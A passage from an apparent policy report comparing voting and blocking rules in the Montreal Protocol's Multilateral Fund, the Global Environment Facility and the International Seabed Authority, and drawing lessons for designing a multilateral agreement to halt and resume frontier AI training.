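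The Ozone Secretariat says the group majorities are for "ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate the operations of the Fund". Frank Biermann, who studied the Fund in the 1990s, saw its North–South parity as a middle way between United Nations bodies, where developing countries are the majority, and the World Bank, where donors have most of the votes. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman were more guarded, calling the Fund a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study.

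Parity probably made it easier for developing countries to accept the committee's conditions on their projects. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out at 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. It is much harder to judge how much parity contributed to this, because the grants and trade restrictions would have pushed countries in the same direction under a different voting rule.

### Setting the size of the Fund

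The committee can only divide money that donors have agreed to give. According to the Multilateral Fund, the Meeting of the Parties sets each three-year replenishment after a report from the Protocol's technical panel. Article 10 of the amended Protocol applies the same group majorities to the parties' decisions about the Fund, so donors and recipients formally have an equal say over the total too.

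The panel first estimated a need of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. It later lowered the range to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. At the preparatory talks in Bangkok in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted a replenishment that matched the panel's estimate of needs. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to work from countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the Protocol allowed. Australia and the United States added that the previous replenishment had been far more than Article 5 parties needed. That replenishment, for 2024–2026, was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

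The parties settled on $695 million in Kigali in November 2026, after talks that ran into the early hours of the last day. Only $360 million of this is new contributions, and the other $335 million is carried over. The total is 57 percent of the panel's lowest estimate, and the new money is 29 percent. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate. But many delegates thought the sum did not reflect growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

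The donors had a reasonable argument, since a fund with $335 million left over had not run short of cash. They also had the stronger position, because the group majorities let either side block a decision but the donors had less to lose by doing so. Article 5 parties could have rejected the offer, but no vote could have made the donors promise more, and a refusal would have left the Fund without new money.

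Donors can also pledge money and fail to pay it. The Fund's treasurer reports on the state of contributions at every committee meeting, but the Ozone Secretariat's account of the Kigali settlement gives no figure for arrears.

### How a state gets into a group

A member of the Article 5 group must be a developing country, a term the Protocol does not define. It must also have been under the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined the Protocol or at some later time before 1999. The parties drew up a list of developing countries at their first meeting, in 1989, and have since dealt with changes case by case.

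Because the limit is per person, a country with a large population can qualify even if its total consumption is high. China had more than 1.1 billion people in 1990, so it could have used about 340,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States had used in 1986, and still have qualified.

The consumption test also no longer distinguishes between countries, since almost all of them have given up the chemicals it measured. The present groups mostly reflect classifications made decades ago. Kuwait is in the Article 5 group, while Kazakhstan, a former Soviet republic with a much lower income per person, is among the donors. Chile, Saudi Arabia and Singapore no longer count as developing countries for foreign aid, but they are still Article 5 parties.

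A state can change groups if it asks and the other parties agree. Malta and Romania left the Article 5 group this way, and Turkmenistan joined it. The parties have not moved a state against its will, although the United States has tried to persuade them to move China.

China has been an Article 5 party since it joined the Protocol in 1991 and is now the world's largest producer of HFCs. Its status gives it access to the Fund and a slower schedule for cutting HFCs. Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China's developing country status* reported that the US Senate, before ratifying the Kigali Amendment in 2022, voted 96–0 for a declaration that China is not a developing country. *Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, calls China's treatment under environmental agreements favouritism.

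When the American proposal came before the parties in Nairobi in October 2023, they first had to decide whether to discuss it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) records that Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Russia wanted states to be reclassified only at their own request. Kuwait said that the parties should consider more than economic growth, and Bahrain recalled that past decisions had rested on consumption. Kuwait and Bahrain are rich Article 5 parties, so they could have lost that status under a test based on income. A speaker on the other side pointed out that the parties had reclassified countries before, and warned that blocking the item on procedural grounds would set a bad precedent.

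The proposal did not change the classification of China, which sat on the committee as an Article 5 member in 2025. The United States had little chance of winning a vote on it, because Article 5 parties have more than enough votes to defeat any reclassification that needs the support of two-thirds of the parties.

A state can also give up some benefits and keep its classification. In September 2025 China said it would no longer seek the special treatment that World Trade Organization agreements offer developing countries (Moritsugu and Keaten, 2025, *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs*). At the Montreal Protocol talks the following July, it was still arguing for more money for Article 5 parties.

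States can also disagree about regional groups, which affect who gets a seat. In 2026 Kazakhstan, supported by Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, asked the parties to consider the make-up of the Eastern European group. The EU replied that regional groups are informal and that the meeting was the wrong place to discuss them. EcoPortal reports that the parties were still divided over this when the Kigali meeting closed.

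### When a member outgrows its group

China's growth has not changed its formal voting power. It has one vote in the years when it has a seat, and it needs three other Article 5 members to block a decision within its group, as Lesotho or Togo would. Unlike weights based on current consumption, fixed groups give a country no extra votes for expanding a harmful industry.

The disadvantage is that members of a group can come to want different things. A proposal to reserve more of the Fund's money for small consumers might help Lesotho and Togo at China's expense. All three would vote in the Article 5 group, where China could stop the proposal if it found three allies. Those allies would not need to share China's reasons for opposing it, since a large economy can offer trade or aid in return for their votes.

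If China were reclassified, it would still need three allies to block a decision within its group, but it would have to find them among the donors, who have less reason to protect its funding. It would no longer be eligible for grants, and the other parties would expect it to contribute. The Article 5 group would then better represent countries with small industries, but it would lose the member whose cooperation matters most to the phase-down.

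An AI agreement that fixed its groups at signing would eventually face the same problem. A non-frontier state that later built large data centres and trained leading models would keep its vote in the non-frontier group, where it could help block a decision or supply a vote needed to lift the halt. If the other members could move it to the frontier group, they would have a reason to reclassify states before a close vote.

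## The Global Environment Facility

The GEF's double weighted majority counts states and money, much as the first version of the Montreal Protocol counted states and consumption, so the GEF does not have to sort states into groups before counting votes. Its grants pay the extra cost, which a country would not take on for its own sake, of work with global benefits such as protecting species or cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

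### A World Bank pilot that needed wider support

In September 1989 France proposed giving the World Bank extra money for environmental projects, and offered 900 million francs over three years. Germany supported the idea. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999), a history the GEF itself published, reports that 27 delegations attended the final negotiating session, only nine of them from developing countries. Officials from finance ministries dominated the talks. In November 1990 they agreed on a three-year pilot with about $1 billion, which the World Bank would run with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNEP. To take part in decisions, a state had to contribute at least 4 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $5.6 million.

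Boisson de Chazournes (2005), in *The Global Environment Facility (GEF)*, writes that donors wanted to pre-empt other proposals for environmental finance before the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development. Developing countries and UNEP were calling for one or several new "green funds", which the donors refused to consider. But the climate change and biodiversity treaties signed at Rio each needed funding, which gave developing countries bargaining power. According to Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, the members of both treaties accepted the GEF only as an interim arrangement and made a permanent role conditional on reform. However, they could not make donors pay into a different fund.

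### How the double majority became the compromise

By April 1992, participants had agreed that a new voting rule should represent developing countries fairly and also "give due weight to the funding efforts of donor countries", and that neither one vote per state nor votes by contribution would do this. Developing countries still wanted something close to one vote per state, while donors wanted something close to votes by contribution. The donors felt that other countries should not be able to outvote them on how to spend the donors' money.

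*Caught in legal limbo*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, describes a group-majority plan that was among the options at a meeting in Abidjan in December 1992. Seats would be divided into two groups, developed and developing countries, and a decision would need a simple majority in each. If members could not agree on how to allocate money, they would hold a last-resort vote. One version of this vote required support from donors representing a set share of the money, and the other required three-quarters of all the seats. Most countries at Abidjan favoured 30 seats, with 15 for each group.

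In Rome the following March, donor countries proposed adding the two kinds of weight together. Each state would get an equal basic share of the votes, plus a share based on its contributions. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries at the United Nations, rejected any weighting by money, and the discussion ended in stalemate.

Donors need the support of far fewer recipient states when the weights are added together than when they are counted separately. Suppose that 35 donors among 183 states have paid 97 percent of the money, and that basic votes and contribution votes each make up half of the total. The donors would have 58 percent of the combined vote, enough to win a simple majority alone. With a threshold of 60 percent, they would need only about seven recipient states. Under the rule the GEF later adopted, which counts the weights separately, the same 35 donors need 75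 recipient states.

In Beijing in May 1993, the developing countries shifted to supporting a double majority, in which money would count but could not win a vote by itself. In Sjoberg's account, they wanted a large replenishment and realised that weighted votes gave donors a reason to pay. European donors still preferred the single combined count. India Environment Portal's *How the South lost its morality in Beijing* treats the shift as a surrender, because the donors had earlier sought a double vote that would give them a veto. Sjoberg's reading fits the arithmetic better, since developing countries accepted that money would count but avoided a combined count in which donors could nearly always win.

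Voting procedures were still on the agenda that autumn, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but the talks broke down mainly over other matters. The sixth meeting on reform, in Cartagena, Colombia, was supposed to be the last, and it ended in failure on 10 December 1993. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one of the two main obstacles was the ratio of seats between industrialised countries and the rest. An early draft had also left open who would chair the new Council, according to Down To Earth's *The global environmental fiasco*. *GEF Fizzles* reported that the governments committed no money, and criticised them for spending the week on "power politics".

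The Council seats caused much trouble, although they have no effect on a formal vote under the double majority. That vote counts states and the money they contribute, so doubling the number of developing-country members on the Council would change neither total. The negotiators probably expected to settle most business by discussion, where it matters who is in the room and who chairs the meeting.

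The 73 states that met in Geneva in March 1994 agreed on a Council of 32 members. Developing countries got 16 seats, developed countries 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union 2. An elected chair, alternating between recipient and non-recipient members, would share the work with the GEF's chief executive. States no longer had to pay to join. Thirty-four countries pledged $2 billion for the next three years, twice the size of the pilot, and the World Bank stayed on as trustee. The Group of 77 had said it would accept a reformed GEF only with substantial funding, and some donors had said they would provide the funding only if they were satisfied with the reform.

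### What the rule says

Paragraph 25 of GEF's founding document, the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, sets out the double-majority rule. The Council must first seek consensus. If all practicable efforts fail on a matter of substance, "any Member of the Council may require a formal vote". The proposal then needs support from 60 percent of all participating states, and the states in favour must have supplied 60 percent of total contributions. The rule became paragraph 26 in the version sent to member states in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), with the majorities unchanged.

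Council members cast the votes of the states they represent, rather than one vote each. A member may represent a single large donor or a group of more than a dozen small countries, and may split the votes if the states in the group disagree. This matters for groups that mix donors and recipients, such as the one that contains Switzerland and several Central Asian recipients. On the World Bank's board, as Jakobeit points out, a director who represents both donors and recipients has to cast all their votes together.

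Both percentages are based on the whole membership, so abstaining or not taking part has the same effect as voting no. The most recent membership figure in the GEF's evaluations is 183 states, from 2017. With that membership, a proposal needs 110 votes in favour.

| States that do not vote | Votes needed in favour | Share of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 60% |
| 20 | 110 | 67% |
| 40 | 110 | 77% |
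| 60 | 110 | 89% |
| 73 | 110 | 100% |

Abstention has the opposite effect in the Multilateral Fund, where it can lower the number of votes a proposal needs. The GEF's rule protects better against surprise votes in a poorly attended meeting, but it also means a proposal can fail because states don't care enough to vote. This problem is smaller than it looks from the table, since one Council member can cast the votes of a group of states if those states have given the member an answer.

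### Who can block a decision

With 183 participants, any 74 states can block a decision under the rule that 60 percent of participating states must support it. For every five states that join, the number of states needed to pass a proposal rises by three. In 1993 the Group of 77 had 128 members. If all of them took part in the GEF, they could meet the 60 percent test without any donors, and 74 of them could defeat a proposal that every donor supported.

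Small states get most of their influence from the count of states. In 2009 one Council member represented 16 Caribbean countries and another represented 14 Pacific islands. Ten other members, most of them from large donors, each represented only their own country. The Caribbean member could therefore cast more votes in that count than those ten combined.

Donors can block a decision in the count by contributions if together they have supplied more than 40 percent of the total. No donor comes close to this alone. By a rough tally of pledges announced since 1994, Japan, the United States and Germany have each provided around 15 percent, and together about 45 percent, which is enough to block a decision. Any two of them would need allies that have provided about another 10 percent, which might mean Britain alone or Britain and France. These shares are estimates, and official weights depend on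 what donors have actually paid, so a group near 40 percent could fall on either side of the threshold.

In the ten-state example, State A could block a vote to lift the halt alone because it held 45 percent of the compute. The GEF has a similar rule, but no state can block a decision there alone because contributions are spread more evenly.

Council members can also hold up a project without a formal vote. If four of the 32 members think that a project breaks the GEF's rules, they can require the chief executive to bring it to the next Council meeting. The chief executive, who could otherwise endorse the project alone, may then do so only if the Council finds that it complies. If the Council cannot reach consensus on this, the project needs both 60 percent majorities.

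### Weight from past payments

The GEF measures contributions cumulatively, counting everything a state has actually paid since the pilot, including payments to earlier replenishments. Pledges add no voting weight until they are paid. The total also includes the grant value of co-financing and parallel financing during the pilot. This helped the United States, which had put nothing into the pilot's core fund but had run a parallel programme through its own aid agency.

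The original Montreal Protocol weighted countries by consumption, so their weights could have shrunk as they complied. Cumulative weighting avoids this problem because a GEF donor never loses credit for money it has paid. Its share can fall only when others pay more, and it falls slowly because each new round of contributions is small compared with the accumulated total.

The 2026 replenishment began with $3.9 billion, down from $5.33 billion in 2022. The table shows how a round of this size could change the voting weight of three hypothetical donors. It assumes that earlier contributions total $25 billion, which is roughly correct, and that the whole $3.9 billion is new money.

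| Donor | Paid before 2026 | Paid in 2026 | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old donor that keeps its share | $3.75 billion | $0.585 billion | 15% | 15% |
| Old donor that stops paying | $3.75 billion | Nothing | 15% | 13% |
| New donor | Nothing | $0.5 billion | 0% | 1.7% |

The donor that stops paying still has more than seven times the weight of the new donor, which has just supplied an eighth of the round. If every later round were also $3.9 billion, the old donor would still have more than 10 percent of the weight after three rounds without paying, or about twelve years. When contributions fall, the weights shift even more slowly, but the donors' combined weight stays at 100 percent of the money count.

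Giving so much weight to past contributions rewards steady payment and stops a state from buying a large share of the votes with one gift before an important decision. But it also means a former donor can help block the use of money that others are now providing. The paragraph on voting does not adjust for inflation, so a dollar paid in 1995 counts for no more than a dollar paid today, although it bought more.

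The paragraph on voting also does not say whether a donor's past payments would stay in the total if it withdrew, which any participant can do by depositing a notice. If a donor with 15 percent of the total left and its payments still counted, nobody could cast that weight in favour of a proposal, so passing one would need support from states with about 71 percent of the remaining contributions. The donor could therefore make decisions harder by leaving, a strange result for a rule meant to reward contribution. If its payments dropped out of the total, the threshold would stay at 60 percent of what remained.

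### Three decades of consensus

The Council is not known to have taken a formal vote. Jakobeit found none in its first ten years, and Boisson de Chazournes reported the same in 2005. *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009), an evaluation that included interviews with 31 of the 32 Council members, concluded that the Council "has never resorted to voting". The next major review, the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), which went to the Council in November 2017, also describes decision-making by consensus.

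The procedure discourages votes. Under the current rules in GEF (2024), members must first receive the motion in writing, and the vote can take place only at the following meeting. The Council normally meets twice a year, so a member who demands a vote usually has to wait about six months for it. The public summary of the meeting records each state's vote, so a government that voted to stop a neighbour's project would be publicly identified.

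When the Council decides by correspondence, however, silence counts as consent. The chief executive circulates a proposal, and it passes after at least two weeks unless a member objects. If the proposal involves money, two-thirds of the members must also reply. One objection sends the proposal to the next meeting. Some members told Pérez del Castillo that the secretariat was using this method too often for important decisions that needed discussion.

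The Council can reach consensus without everybody agreeing. Pérez del Castillo notes that the chairs judge when there is consensus, and that they might count anything from unanimity to a simple majority. At the June 2020 meeting, China reportedly objected to a project in Bhutan because it covered the Sakteng Wildlife Sanctuary, which China claimed was in a disputed area. Bhutan rejected the claim. The Council reportedly approved the project without a formal vote, and the record of the meeting included both countries' statements.

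China would almost certainly have lost a formal vote, because it had one vote in the count of states and only a small share of the contributions. The other members could therefore safely proceed over its objection, and China had little to gain by demanding a vote that would have shown how isolated it was. It may also have cared more about putting its territorial claim on record than about stopping the grant.

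### Whether an unused vote shapes bargaining

The political scientist Ngaire Woods, whose 1998 account Jakobeit relies on, argued that Council members informally tally how a vote would go from what they hear in discussion. On this view, members drop proposals that would fail either test and amend others until they would pass both. Pérez del Castillo similarly thought that donors' weighted votes had a large influence on decisions even though no one cast them.

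The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin and consists mostly of what insiders and observers say about how members think. Woods was writing only four years after the reform, and Jakobeit's paper, which the German development ministry commissioned, recommended trying a double majority at the World Bank. The Bhutan case fits the theory, but the Council might have approved that project under almost any voting rule.

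The Resource Allocation Framework, a formula for dividing GEF money among countries, is a harder test. The United States had pressed for grants to depend partly on how well a country governed itself, and many recipients disliked the idea. The GEF had 176 participants in July 2005, so 71 states could have blocked the framework in a formal vote. But the Council adopted it at a special meeting that ended on 1 September. Four years later, Pérez del Castillo reported complaints that a minority of members had pushed it through without proper discussion.

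If members bargain mainly by counting likely votes, developing countries should have been able to stop the framework or get large changes to it. They may have won some concessions in private. But donors were also negotiating the next replenishment, and Boisson de Chazournes notes that the size of the American contribution was undecided. Recipients had less reason to use their veto over GEF spending if doing so would lead donors to contribute less.

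About three-quarters of those interviewed in 2009 said that the replenishment negotiations, which the donors ran, largely determined the strategic goals and priorities that the Council later approved. Recipients seemed resigned to this and were unwilling to challenge it openly. In June 2009 the Council agreed to admit four representatives of recipient countries to future replenishment meetings, where they could speak but could not veto the outcome.

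Large donors can put pressure on each other in the same way. In Beijing in 1993, France said its contribution should be one-third of the American share, and Germany also made its payment depend on what the United States gave. A single donor could thus reduce the whole fund by holding back future payments, although the voting rule counts past payments and no donor had enough weight to block a decision alone.

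Consensus also favours members who can prepare well. Jakobeit reports that some Council members from developing countries lacked the technical staff or the interest in environmental policy to argue effectively. In a formal vote, a poorly prepared delegation would have the same weight in the count of states as a well-prepared one. Under consensus, that equal weight helps a delegation only if it knows enough to recognise a bad proposal and can persuade others that enough members would vote to block it.

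Many small states do not feel well represented even within their own groups. Pérez del Castillo interviewed recipient countries without a Council seat and found that 87 percent were dissatisfied with how their groups worked. They complained of rare meetings, poor information and representatives who ignored their needs. By default, a group chooses its Council member by consensus or, if that fails, by the same double majority within the group. A state whose representative does not speak for it has little influence on an informal tally, even though its vote would count fully in a formal one.

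The 2017 review was more positive overall. In its survey, 73 percent of respondents agreed that the GEF was effectively governed, and its interviews found a high level of trust among Council members. But only about a third of those invited answered the survey, and the respondents included staff of the GEF and its partner agencies. The review also found that the Instrument and the rules of procedure no longer fully matched how the GEF worked.

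The double majority seems to have a limited effect. It probably prevents proposals that one side strongly opposes from reaching the Council in their original form, and it lets members proceed when a lone objector would clearly lose a vote. It has not stopped donors from setting the main priorities, because their strongest threat is to pay less in the next funding round.

### Decisions that need every state's consent

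The double majority applies only to the Council. The Assembly, in which every participating state is represented, can act only by consensus. Only the Assembly can amend or end the Instrument, and only on the Council's recommendation. The World Bank, UNDP and UNEP must then adopt the change under their own rules. A single state could therefore block an amendment lowering the two 60 percent thresholds to 55 percent, even if the amendment's supporters held both majorities in the Council.

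This limits the GEF's value as a precedent for lifting an AI halt. Its members let a double majority decide how to spend money within an agreed framework, but not whether the framework should continue. A vote to end a halt would be closer to a decision about the framework itself, while a vote to permit one training run under agreed safety conditions would be closer to a spending decision.

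## Deep-sea mining: group votes in the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority is responsible for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and it votes on whether companies may mine there. This is closer to what the members of an AI halt would have to decide than the grants that the Multilateral Fund and the GEF vote on. Mining companies are mainly interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where fist-sized nodules on the seabed contain nickel, cobalt and manganese.

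Nobody has yet mined these nodules on a commercial scale. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports 31 exploration contracts. The Authority has not approved any commercial mining, which the treaty calls "exploitation".

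### A second bargain to bring in the industrial states

States finished negotiating the convention in 1982, but most industrial countries refused to join because of its terms for seabed mining. By July 1994, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994), 61 states had ratified it, almost all of them developing countries. They had enough votes to control the Authority, but few of the companies and little of the technology needed to mine.

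Talks between 1990 and 1994 produced a second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994). It removed the convention's production limits and compulsory transfer of mining technology, and members no longer had to finance the Authority's own mining company. It also gave the states with the largest economic interests separate group votes in the Council, the body that decides on mining applications. These votes mainly reassured industrial countries that the majority would not shut their companies out, whereas the group votes in London in 1990 had reassured developing countries that were taking on new limits.

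### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

The Assembly, in which every member has one vote, elects the 36 members of the Council. The agreement sorts most of them into four voting groups, called chambers.

| Seats | Who qualifies | Voting chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | States with more than 2 percent of world consumption or net imports of the minerals | Consumers |
| 4 | States from among the eight with the largest investments in seabed mining | Investors |
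| 4 | Major net exporters that mine the same minerals at home, including at least two developing states | Exporters |
| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands, landlocked states and those with large populations | Developing states |
| 18 | States chosen for regional balance | Developing states, if the member is one; otherwise none |

Summaries often get the chambers wrong. GRID-Arendal's *The International Seabed Authority governance structure* counts five, one for each row of the table. Forethought correctly counts four but puts all 24 members from the last two rows in the developing states' chamber, when the agreement includes only the developing states among them. Each region must have at least one of the 18 regional seats, so some go to Eastern Europe and Western Europe, where most members are not developing countries. Members in these seats that are not developing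 countries count toward the overall majority but have no chamber.

These groups follow economic interests more closely than the two groups in the Montreal Protocol. Before it elects the Council, the Assembly lists the states that qualify for each group, and the consumers' list uses the last five years of statistics. A country that starts importing large amounts of nickel can therefore move into the consumers' group without anyone having to decide whether it is still a developing country. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one, so governments have some room to choose the group where their vote will count most.

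The exporters' chamber includes countries that would compete with seabed mines. Three of its four members can block an ordinary decision to allow mining, and they might do so to protect the price of their own metals. Members of a chamber can use their veto for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the agreement.

### What a chamber must do to block a decision

The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, most proposals on matters of substance need two-thirds of the members who vote, which is 24 votes if all 36 members vote. A proposal also fails if a majority in any single chamber opposes it.

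Forethought's summary gives the rule as a two-thirds vote and "the majority of each chamber", but also quotes a more accurate description, "a majority or tie vote in each chamber". The difference matters because three of the chambers have four members, so ties are likely. The table compares the two versions.

| Votes in a chamber of four | If every chamber had to give a majority | Under the agreement |
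|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 1 against | Passes this chamber | Passes this chamber |
| 2 for, 2 against | Fails | Passes this chamber |
| 1 for, 3 against | Fails | Fails |
| 1 for, 2 against, 1 abstaining | Fails | Unclear |

Suppose that 26 of the 36 members support a proposal, and that the four investors split evenly. The proposal passes if no other chamber has a majority against it. If one of the two supporting investors then switches to opposing it, the proposal fails, although 25 members still support it.

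The last row is unclear because the agreement does not specify whether "a majority in any one of the chambers" means a majority of the chamber's members or of those voting. Two opponents are a majority of the three who voted, but only half of the chamber's four members. The Multilateral Fund's rule has a similar gap, and in both bodies the gap would matter only in a close vote.

### When the Council must vote to refuse

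The Council uses a different procedure for most mining applications. The Legal and Technical Commission, a smaller expert body, first reviews the applicant's plan of work. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless it votes to reject it. Rejection needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each of the four chambers.

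If the Council takes no decision, the plan passes after a set period, normally 60 days. In 2026 the Council's March meeting ended on the 19th and its next one began almost four months later, on 13 July. A recommendation that arrived early in that gap could have taken effect before the members met again, unless they had extended the period or acted by correspondence. A record from Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows that the Council acted by correspondence during the pandemic, when it approved a Jamaican-sponsored exploration plan under a silence procedure similar to the GEF's.

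If the commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan, but only by the ordinary vote. The commission's advice therefore determines whether the default is approval or refusal.

| | Commission recommends approval | Commission does not recommend approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Rejecting the plan | Approving the plan |
| Votes needed if all 36 members vote | 24 to reject | 24 to approve |
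| Test in each chamber | A majority for rejection | No majority against approval |
| Smallest blocking minority | Two members of a four-member chamber | Three members of a four-member chamber |
| Result if the vote fails | The plan is approved | The plan is not approved |

Suppose 20 members oppose a mine and 16 support it. If the commission has not recommended the plan, supporters are eight votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve it, and the mine cannot go ahead. If the commission has recommended it, opponents are four votes short of the two-thirds needed to reject it, and the mine is approved. The same split produces opposite results because the two-thirds requirement favours the default, which depends on the commission's recommendation.

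The chambers make this effect much stronger. If 34 members vote to reject a recommended plan and two investors vote to keep it, the investors' chamber is tied and the plan is approved. If those two supporters sat in different four-member chambers, each chamber would vote three to one for rejection and the plan would fail. The voting provisions do not bar a state from voting on an application it sponsors, so a sponsor in the investors' chamber would need only one ally there.

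Abstentions also help the applicant. If two investors abstain and the other two vote opposite ways, there is no majority for rejection, so one state's vote is enough to save the plan.

This arrangement makes sense if the main risk is that a political majority will refuse good applications after companies have spent years exploring, but it is much harder to defend if the main risk is permanent damage from a bad project. The agreement partly addresses the risk of damage by relying on the commission's expert review. But the commission decides by a simple majority of the members voting, so one vote there can determine whether an applicant needs 24 supporters in the Council or as few as two.

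An AI agreement could copy the Council's chambers exactly and still give non-frontier states very little control over new training. If training runs went ahead unless every group voted to stop them, a few frontier states could approve each other's projects. Readers would not learn this from a treaty summary that mentioned only the two-thirds majority and the four chambers.

### A rulebook that needs consensus

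Before commercial mining starts, the Authority is supposed to adopt a mining code covering matters such as environmental protection and payments to the Authority. Article 161 of the convention requires the Council to adopt such rules by consensus, with no fallback to the ordinary two-thirds vote. The 1994 agreement kept this requirement, so a single Council member can block the code.

Blocking the code may not block mining. Under the agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for exploitation can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the treaties and any provisional rules. The Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made this request in June 2021. The code was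 still unfinished when the two years ran out in July 2023.

States have disagreed about whether the Council can still say no at that point. The word "consider" suggests that it can, while "approve" suggests that it cannot. The two-year rule has not yet led to a mine, but because of it, states opposed to mining cannot safely rely on delaying the code to prevent it. A halt agreement could have the same weakness if it required consensus on safety standards but let training resume when members missed a deadline for agreeing on them.

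The mining code was still unfinished when the Authority's 2026 session ended. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Council's March meeting left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unresolved. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 disagreements in the draft. In July the Council delayed the rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Assembly then also failed to agree on them.

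### Support for a moratorium

Many states want a moratorium until scientists better understand the harm that mining would do. The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?* describes a study of a test by The Metals Company, in which collecting nodules reduced the abundance and diversity of seabed life by around 30 percent. Supporters of the moratorium include Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The environmental group WWF counted more than 45 supporting countries after Mauritius, Mozambique and Congo joined, according to Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

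This is far from enough to win a vote in the Assembly. It has 172 members, so a two-thirds majority would take 115 votes if everyone voted. Under the convention's text, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, that two-thirds must also be a majority of the members taking part in the session. Even then, the Assembly could not act alone where the Council also has authority. The 1994 agreement requires it to act on the Council's recommendation in those cases, and if it disagrees, it can only send the recommendation back.

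The moratorium's supporters have more influence over individual decisions in the Council. Thirteen of the 36 members can defeat an ordinary proposal to approve a mine, and fewer can do it if they control a chamber. But rejecting a plan that the commission has recommended takes two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber. A moratorium that changed the default for applications would help the supporters far more than a few extra seats.

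### The United States licenses mining under its own law

The United States has never ratified the convention. It attends the Authority's meetings as an observer and, until recently, followed its standards. But under its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, it claims the right to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits under this law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.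 This area partly overlaps areas where two sister companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, have exploration contracts with the Authority.

The United States had issued no permit for commercial mining by November 2026, although some headlines suggested that one was close. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that NOAA would decide on the application by mid-December. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*, a French report of the same announcement, specified that the decision concerned certification. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* listed the steps after certification: a draft environmental impact statement, public comments, a final statement and a decision on the permit.

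The company had expected to finish the whole process by the end of March 2027. Van Dyke reports in an industry newsletter, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, that a senior NOAA official told an industry conference the first commercial permit would come within twelve months.

Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that NOAA has already certified an application to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Despite the headline, NOAA had not yet granted the licence. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had kept relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). American courts may therefore delay mining that the Authority has no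 power to stop.

### How other states have responded

China's foreign ministry said in April 2025 that the American order violated international law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned of a "Wild West" in which each nation would make its own rules. But governments are not united. A&O Shearman reports that Japan has strengthened its cooperation with the United States on critical mineral supplies. Grist reports that the United States has an agreement with the Cook Islands about mining in Cook Islands waters.

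The Authority cannot cancel an American permit, but it can pressure companies that also hold its contracts. The Legal and Technical Commission opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, largely because of The Metals Company's two subsidiaries. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in response. On 18 July 2026, the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give the subsidiaries the information they had requested and to observe due process (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026).

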